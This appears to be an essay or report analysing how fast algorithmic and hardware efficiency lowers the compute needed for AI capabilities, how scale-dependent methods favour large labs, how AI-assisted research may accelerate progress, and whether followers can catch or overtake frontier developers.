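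Part of the bend could also be an artefact of the test. Mowshowitz notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that newer models train more heavily on code and so have an advantage on this test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and other material. The choice of text made little difference to the results, which offers some reassurance.

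Anthropic's data show a much smaller acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes the company's own loss curve. According to 机器之心's figures, loss fell by about 0.02 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, then about twice as fast through November, the date of an unreleased model. The two companies' changes in pace are comparable, but their loss values are not, because they use different test texts.

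METR's separate 11-week investigation of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), also points to a doubling. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR's estimate is better evidence of faster algorithmic progress than OpenAI's chart, because METR could also look at the compute.

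Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic said only "most", so its very largest models may have used more, and an estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5 could still be right.

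Even perfect measurements of loss would not capture the effects of post-training. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, but on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o1. Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same loss, performance still improved with newer models, at about half the rate of the open-weight frontier as a whole.

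OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, without an equally large jump in the capabilities index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer answers. For now, nobody can convert OpenAI's loss curve into a yearly efficiency gain.

### How long a follower has to wait

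Suppose that a capability requires C0 FLOP today, a follower can afford C1, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is C0 ÷ g^t. The follower can afford it when that equals C1, which happens after

t = ln(C0/C1) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP and a follower can afford only 10^23. The requirement has to fall 1,000-fold before the follower can reach the capability. With the same chip and rental prices as before, and at 35 per cent of peak speed, the 10^26 FLOP run costs $120 million to $240 million and the 10^23 FLOP run costs $120,000 to $240,000. The last column of the table shows the wait for someone with only 10^22 FLOP, which is about what a single AI chip can complete in a year.

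| Yearly gain | Requirement halves every | Wait with 10^23 FLOP | Wait with 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

An error in the starting compute matters less than an error in the rate of improvement. If the capability actually requires 10^27 FLOP, the follower waits another 2.1 years at 3-fold a year, one year at 10-fold, and about seven months at 60-fold.

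Cheaper chips shorten the wait. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, as in Heim and Pilz's figures, a follower with a fixed dollar budget can multiply g by 1.4, and the three main answers fall to 4.8, 2.6 and 1.6 years. But the formula covers only the final training run, and other development costs may not fall at the same rate.

The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which is a big assumption when AI is speeding up research. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. If the gain were 3-fold in the first year and 60-fold a year after that, the follower with 10^23 FLOP would wait 2.4 years instead of 6.3. Gains could also slow if the easiest savings run out.

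Barnett uses the same range of 3-fold to 60-fold, and concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Without such restrictions, how long a policy works depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose a government starts monitoring every training run above 10^23 FLOP at the start of 2027, to control a capability that then takes 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, nobody could train that capability below the threshold until the spring of 2033. If it falls 60-fold a year, someone could do it by September 2028.

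## Does finding better algorithms itself take large amounts of compute?

These waiting times assume that better methods help developers with small budgets as much as those with large ones, which is often untrue. Some methods help only in large training runs, and researchers may need large experiments to discover a method. If either problem is severe, better algorithms cannot substitute for compute, and algorithmic progress helps the companies with the most chips stay ahead. The evidence suggests that how much a method helps depends heavily on the scale of the training run. Discovering methods has taken surprisingly little compute so far, but the amount is rising fast.

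### Methods that pay off at scale

Josephson calls an advance *compute-independent* if it helps small models as well as large ones, and *compute-dependent* if it does little for small models, or even makes them worse, but becomes valuable as training runs grow. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, is compute-independent. It sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is compute-dependent. It attracted little interest in 2019 because small models weren't short of memory, but it became important once models were much larger.

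A little algebra shows how the payoff can depend on scale. Loss, minus the part that no model could remove, tends to fall as a power of training compute, which makes a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Suppose the steepness of the line is α with an old method and β with a new one. If a developer trains with the new method and *C* FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is

gain = constant × C^(β/α − 1)

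When the two lines are equally steep, the exponent is zero and the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the new line is 30 per cent steeper, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If such a method breaks even at 10^18 FLOP, it is 4 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and 256 times at 10^26 FLOP. A researcher who tried it at 10^17 FLOP would find it only half as efficient as the old method, and might well abandon it.

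*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether real methods behave like this. It starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looks for the inventions responsible.

The first experiments were *ablations*, which remove or replace one component of a model at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They used a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the components cut the compute needed by less than half, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, which reads text one piece at a time, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested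 advances brought the total to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found most of the missing gain. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly poor level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. By contrast, a "retro" Transformer without four later refinements improved with scale almost exactly as fast as a modern one, so those refinements gave about the same proportional saving at every size tested.

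They also calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most extra compute into model size. Two years later the "Chinchilla" study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The difference between the two rules matters little in small training runs and more in large ones. The following breakdown extrapolates all the effects to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply.

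| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Advances that help equally at all scales | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88 per cent of the total. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over the whole period might have brought a gain of only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give hardware in ten years.

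### What this does to the waiting times

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, the gains from using more compute can look like a stream of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all have the same design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it does not rise when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the design has not changed.

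A follower trying to match an existing Transformer model cannot gain again by switching from LSTMs, so a historical rate that includes that switch underestimates the wait. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives rough estimates based on an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, which projected as far as 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Even at fixed compute, most of the gain came from the Transformer.

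However, scale-dependence can't explain all the estimates of fast algorithmic progress. Catch-up studies such as Scher's use only recent models, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers does not inflate their estimates. Ho also points out in his Epoch AI essay that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more naturally than scale-dependence does.

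The 3,360-fold figure is also uncertain because the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the measured lines across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent of the formula above would change the gain by a factor of about three.

Gundlach and colleagues also didn't run experiments on data or post-training, where gains could grow or shrink with scale. Their estimate treats *mixture-of-experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning may also need a fairly capable model to start from, because the model must sometimes succeed for training to reward it, but nobody has measured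 how the benefit changes with scale. But Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs and hurt very large ones, so a small developer would gain more from that technique than a leader.

### Discovery has been cheaper

The Transformer may help a large developer as much as having hundreds of times more compute, but inventing it took very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the models trained for the original paper, including those that tested variations, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Google's researchers trained them on one machine with eight chips. A single modern AI chip running at 35 per cent of its peak speed could repeat the work in about 32 hours, for less than $100 in rent.

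Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. An innovation can require fast hardware even if its experiments use few operations. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many processors, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100 chips.

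Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. About half would still have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a limit of eight H100s, which together cost $12 to $24 an hour to rent at the prices used earlier. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

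Barnett's figures have two large gaps. The first is the compute used for failed experiments, which published papers rarely include, and for checking that a method still helps in large models, which they often leave to later work. This missing compute could be substantial, since OpenAI spent far more on experiments in 2024 than on its final training runs. The second gap is that Barnett's catalogue omits methods that closed companies kept secret and all of post-training. However, published experiments may have used far more compute than they needed, and researchers under a compute cap would probably waste less.

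Discovering better algorithms is also taking more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Renting that compute would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which a large company could still easily afford but most university groups could not.

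### Why both findings can be true

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much a method helps once someone uses it, while Barnett measured how much compute its inventors used to develop it. A method can take little compute to invent and still give the largest benefit to whoever has the most chips. The Transformer is the clearest example. Its advantage was already visible in tiny models, so its inventors did not need a frontier training run to notice it.

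Barnett's "half" is a count that gives every innovation equal weight, but one invention may have supplied 72 per cent of the gain, and both of his caps would have allowed it. If so, his case against relying on caps is stronger than the count suggests, at least for the past.

It is harder to say whether researchers can usually recognise a method whose benefits depend on scale from a small experiment. Josephson argued that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on Josephson's LessWrong post replied that the three largest advances it identified had all started at very small scale, though their modern versions probably benefited from larger experiments. Researchers can also train several small models, measure how steeply the loss falls with scale, and extrapolate.

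Extrapolation can fail, though. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models behind it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods look worse than existing ones in every experiment that researchers have the budget to run, but would do better at a larger scale. This is hard to test, and Barnett's catalogue could not contain such methods because nobody would have adopted them.

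Large labs have an advantage in finding better algorithms even if they never use a full frontier run for research. Josephson notes that their "small" experiments can use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Forethought adds that bigger experiments make good ideas easier to recognize. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by roughly 100-fold at today's scale, so researchers would need little skill to notice. Extra compute can therefore partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

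### When AI does the research

AI models now do some of this research themselves, which could make skilled labour plentiful and leave experimental compute as the scarce input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the trade-off by Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast with ten times as much labour and the same compute, and ten times as fast with ten times as much of both. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but they illustrate how extra researchers can speed up progress a great deal while compute still matters.

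Anthropic provides the best real test, but the results are hard to interpret. METR found that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica notes that the speed-up falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other labs. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

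METR discounted training compute as a cause, but experimental compute is separate. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had more ideas to test would have a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Allowing for that extra compute cuts AI's share of the speed-up to below half.

AI could also make each experiment more useful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight research tasks included selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. On each task, the model proposed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them on one H100, with a budget of 40 chip-hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and budget, and models were compared with the best human attempt on each task.

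Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as these experts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the experts' best attempt took 40 hours to reach a given score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

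The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models were mostly getting better at reaching a good result quickly, and less so at going far beyond it. They were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from random variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, a setup closer to ordinary research, efficiency roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

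None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the test provides little evidence about who would find the next Transformer. It also couldn't detect an idea that helps only at scale, because every experiment had to fit on one chip.

### Could research speed itself up without more chips?

If AI improves algorithms and better algorithms produce better AI researchers, progress might accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. People call this a *software intelligence explosion*. In many models of it, the outcome depends on a number called *r*:

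r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

When *r* is above 1, each round of improvement more than offsets the growing difficulty of the next, and progress accelerates. When it is below 1, progress gradually slows. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Scale-dependent algorithms inflate past estimates of *r*, because part of the measured gain came from training with more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until they outrun the available training compute. In that case, automated researchers could make a large advance in algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before benefiting from it.

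Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is probably small because of how he guesses AI companies measure progress. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

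The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. If the company had compared its 2026 methods with those of a decade earlier, compute would have grown far more and the distortion could have been huge. But even the modest correction might push *r* below the threshold. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers *r* by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to settle this, since outsiders can't run them.

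METR's report gives Davidson a little more reason to expect acceleration. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he says the speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The speed-up does not rule out compute limiting progress to several times today's pace. It also does not show what would happen with fixed training compute, because Anthropic's compute was still growing.

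### Which developers benefit

Large labs gain the most from algorithms whose benefits grow with scale, and they can best afford the rising cost of experiments. A company that spent $25 billion a year on research compute could in principle pay for 10,000 to 20,000 experiments of the size Barnett projects for 2028, while a group with $2 million could pay for about one. The company can therefore afford to test many unpromising ideas.

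Small groups benefit from discoveries that took little compute, like those Barnett recorded, and from any method that works best in small runs. TasteVal helps both small groups and large labs. A small group that could never have hired a frontier researcher can now buy good experimental judgement for a few hundred dollars, which removes one of its main disadvantages. A large lab can apply the same judgement to thousands of times as many chips, and it may have a stronger unreleased model to do the research.

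Small groups are therefore much better placed to invent a frontier method than to build a frontier model with it. The companies with the most compute gain the most from a scale-dependent method once it is published, and a small group that keeps one secret still needs someone else's chips to get its full value.

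## Does cheaper training create new leaders or only faster followers?

A group that can't afford to build this year's best model will probably be able to build one like it in a few years, as methods and chips improve. By then the leaders will have used the same improvements to build something better. Cheaper training alone therefore creates followers, and a new leader needs an advantage that the existing leaders lack. But the followers may get so close that leading no longer matters much. Whether they do depends largely on how one measures capability.

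### Why the order stays the same

The distinction between the access effect and the performance effect began as an argument about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) partly disputed the common intuition that AI systems able to learn from less data would erode the advantage of companies with the most data. If everyone's data becomes more useful, and more data always helps, the company with the most data still has the best system.

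Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied this reasoning to compute. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars in training, and hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys. Algorithms then turn those operations into performance, *p*:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Pilz and colleagues call the combined function *compute investment efficiency*. Better chips or algorithms shift the whole curve of performance against investment, so a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Both effects come from the same shift, so a follower can't normally gain from one without the leader gaining from the other.

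The model has three kinds of developer: large investors trying to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little compute. A useful capability, X, appears once performance passes a certain level. As efficiency rises, large investors reach X first because they started with the highest performance. Companies follow, and eventually so do individuals and academic groups. By the time companies have X, large investors may already have a more advanced capability, Y.

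Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But if a leader publishes a model's weights or has them stolen, others gain the capability immediately.

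Leaders should also be the first to reach most dangerous capabilities, because these probably require high performance. Heim and Pilz use the term *critical period* for the time between a leader discovering such a capability and many others gaining it. Governments can use this time to prepare, and leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

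This plan has some weak points. Developers may not notice a dangerous capability until after they have released the model. Defence may also be much harder than attack in some fields. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Some specialised tools also need little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

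Pilz and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to shrink when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly improve on them. The ceiling can also be practical, as with an app that has to recognise only a few spoken commands and gains nothing from understanding rare words. Rapidly diminishing returns have a similar effect, and the gap could also narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of new capabilities.

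Even then, the leader may keep its customers by building its model into products that people already use, or by using early profits to grow and cut its costs. In trading or litigation, where one side wins at the other's expense, a slightly better model may be worth far more than the second best. Tucker and colleagues add that large companies often gain more from the same improvement. A system that increases user engagement by 5 per cent is worth much more to a company with a billion users than to one with a million.

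### One budget gap, three outcomes

How the capability gap changes depends on how capability grows with compute. Suppose a leader spends 100 times as much as a follower, and both budgets stay constant. If better methods and cheaper chips multiply the follower's effective compute by 10 each year, in two years it will have as much as the leader has today.

In the logarithmic case, the leader's effective compute also grows 10-fold a year, and every 10-fold increase adds 10 points to a developer's score, without limit. In the levelling-off case, every 10-fold increase halves the distance between a developer's score and the maximum of 100. In the scale-dependent case, scores follow the logarithmic rule, but new methods work better in larger training runs, so the leader's effective compute grows 20-fold a year. Each cell in the table is the leader's score minus the follower's.

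| Year | Logarithmic | Levelling off | Scale-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| 1 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 90 − 60 = 30 | 33 − 10 = 23 |
| 2 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 95 − 80 = 15 | 46 − 20 = 26 |
| 3 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 97.5 − 90 = 7.5 | 59 − 30 = 29 |
| 4 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 98.75 − 95 = 3.75 | 72 − 40 = 32 |

In the logarithmic and levelling-off cases, the follower reaches every score exactly two years after the leader. The gap in scores closes in the levelling-off case only because two years of progress adds fewer and fewer points. In the scale-dependent case, the delay grows, and the follower needs 3.2 years to match the score the leader reaches in year 4. The history of the Transformer suggests that scale-dependence is real, though nobody knows how strong it is for the newest methods.

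The assumption of constant budgets also favors the follower. If the leader tripled its spending every year, the logarithmic gap would grow by nearly 5 points a year.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the levelling-off case is the realistic one, even when the leader's spending grows exponentially. Their "meek" models are ones that developers train on a small, fixed budget, $1,000 in the main example. They take their formula for loss from research on the Chinchilla scaling law:

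loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is effective compute. Loss can't fall below 1.7 however much compute a developer uses, so extra compute can only shrink the first term.

Cheaper hardware raises everyone's effective compute 1.4-fold a year and better algorithms raise it another 2.8-fold, which together make 3.9-fold. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Both developers start with the same compute, C0. After *t* years, the follower's loss exceeds the leader's by

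gap = 1070 × C0^(−0.155) × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

At first the gap grows because the leader improves faster. Later the leader has almost nothing left to gain while the follower is still improving, so the gap shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.9) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.6) = 3.3 years

The gap in loss peaks at 0.20, when the leader outspends the follower about 70 to 1. After ten years the leader outspends the follower about 340,000 to 1, yet the gap has fallen to 0.09. After twenty years the gap is 0.01, but by then the leader would have to spend more than $100 trillion on a single training run. No one could spend that much, but this weakens the argument only slightly, because a leader that stopped increasing its budget would be even easier to catch.

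The timing of the peak is much less certain than the shape. An older scaling law, with an exponent of 0.057, delays the peak to nine or ten years. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that money may not give any company or country a large lasting advantage under the current approach to AI. They call the period when only large organisations have powerful models a "governance window", in which regulation can be more targeted.

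They expect even faster convergence for people who only want to run a model. Assuming, conservatively, that the price of running a model of a given quality falls 9-fold a year, they calculate that a user with a fixed budget soon catches up with the best available model. But somebody still has to train that model, so falling prices widen access without adding leaders.

Their own check against real models gave mixed results. The best cheap-to-run models were converging with the best models overall, but in a comparison by model size, the gap seemed constant or growing.

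They also acknowledge that the argument is about models learning to imitate a fixed body of human text. A model trained by reinforcement learning, or on data it generates itself, might keep acquiring new skills. That is a big exception in 2026. For example, GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, but o1 did far better on benchmarks.

### Can a small gap in loss matter a great deal?

Small differences in accuracy can add up over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step correctly with probability *p* and can't fix its mistakes. The number of steps it can complete without error half the time is

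H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has the same chance of completing 693. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The formula assumes constant accuracy, so it is only a rough guide.

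Under the scaling law in *Meek Models*, a hundredfold advantage in effective compute roughly halves the part of the loss that developers can reduce. If errors fall in proportion, the leader can complete tasks about twice as long as the follower can, and this ratio holds even when both make hardly any errors. So a difference in ability can remain even as the gap in loss disappears. Still, doubling the task length is a modest gain from a hundred times the compute.

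*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, generalizes the argument. It shows that the result depends on whether the measure of performance has an upper limit. The paper again assumes that the leader's effective compute grows exponentially faster than the follower's. Under any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the gap eventually closes. Under a measure without one, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That double logarithm grows very slowly, rising only from 4.1 to 4.8 as compute increases from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP.

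Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. They start a leader and a follower together at GPT-4's release in March 2023. The leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR found for past models, and the follower moves along the same path at about 55 per cent of the speed. Their formulas give the following results.

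| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.3 hours | 58 minutes | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. By year ten, someone who only needs help with one-hour tasks has little reason to pay for the leader's model, but someone with a project that would take a person several years has no substitute for it.

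Time horizons may not keep growing like this. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that if compute growth halved, time horizon growth would halve too. Their model assumes that AI research can't speed itself up without more compute.

Defenders of convergence can reply that many people don't need unlimited ability. Fogelson and colleagues point out that chess engines may keep improving for a very long time, yet any cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion. Only someone who wants to beat other engines needs the best one. Fogelson and colleagues expect the same mixture in AI, with a few developers dominating some uses and many competing in others.

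The mixture also affects how long leaders can keep outspending everyone else. If customers stop paying extra for better models, the leaders' revenue may no longer support larger training runs, and the compute gap could shrink. But even where abilities eventually converge, the leader's lead can grow for years beforehand.

### What a follower needs to overtake

Cheaper training can bring a developer close to the leader without putting it ahead. A developer with 1% of the leader's compute needs methods 100 times as efficient to match it. It also has to keep those methods secret, because otherwise the leader can use them with 100 times as much compute.

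*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much methods differ between developers, using 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It divides each model's performance into contributions from training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and anything particular to that model.

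Compute explained 77 per cent of the best model's performance in the first part of the period and 88 per cent in the last. Better methods mattered more for models behind the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. These findings support the view that efficiency gains mostly help followers reach existing capabilities, while leaders rely on compute for new ones.

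Some developers had much better methods than others, with efficiency differing by up to 61-fold, but the largest differences were among smaller models. Even a 61-fold advantage would not quite close a hundredfold compute gap, and the study gives little reason to expect an advantage that large at the frontier.

The figures for the frontier are uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the best model in the data, Mertens and colleagues used an outsider's guess of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Leaving out models with such guesses didn't change the main pattern. The main analysis also excluded models that reason at length before answering. When they were included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute.

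The link between the largest training run and the best model has also weakened since then. Some of the models with which Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 took far less compute than Grok 4. But Anthropic was already a large, rich developer, so its success shows that one rich developer can overtake another with a smaller final run, not that a poor one can.

### When staying ahead isn't enough

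A leader can stay far ahead while others gain a capability that is dangerous in itself. Suppose a model in the earlier example becomes dangerous at 40 points. The leader reaches that level after two years in the logarithmic case and after about 18 months in the scale-dependent case, while the follower reaches it in year 4 in both. A larger lead gives everyone more warning but doesn't delay the follower, whose progress depends on its own budget and on the methods and chips available to it.

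Fogelson and colleagues think that some dangers arise once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. Further improvement may then add little to the harm. Other dangers depend more on relative ability. An attacker's chance of breaking into a computer network depends partly on how good the defender's tools are, so a leader that shares better defensive tools can reduce the risk even as attack tools spread.

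A capability can therefore spread widely even if one company keeps its lead at the frontier. Dozens of developers could build the 40-point model while the same company keeps building the best one. A regulator that supervised only that company would cover everyone able to build a 40-point model until year 4, but not after.

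## How cheaply can a finished capability be copied?

The followers in those examples waited until they could afford to train their own models. They can often get a similar capability sooner by copying one that somebody else paid for. They can retrain it with newer methods, train on the leader's answers, download published weights, or steal unpublished ones. Retraining a model close to the frontier costs millions of dollars in compute, while downloading one costs almost nothing. By most estimates from 2026, the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

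### Why a few chips can run what thousands trained

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token in the training data, which contains trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts its training at 4 × 10^24 operations. A 1,000-token answer takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, less than a tenth of a second's work for one AI chip at full speed. Training the model took as many operations as producing 54 billion such answers.

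In practice, memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to run a model, because the whole model has to be loaded even if it uses only some of its parameters at a time. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 18 chips if compressed to half a byte per parameter. That is very little hardware for a company, though it is a lot for one person.

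Training also needs all its chips to work together for weeks or months, but the result is a file, and someone who has the file can skip the training. A 2.8-terabyte file takes about six hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the copies can then run on separate machines that never communicate.

### Retraining, distilling, downloading and stealing

Retraining gives a follower full control of its model but costs the most. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would cost $7 million to $14 million at the rental prices used earlier. This final training run is only part of the total cost. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier and may have taken 11 times as much compute. Both scores have margins of error several points wide.

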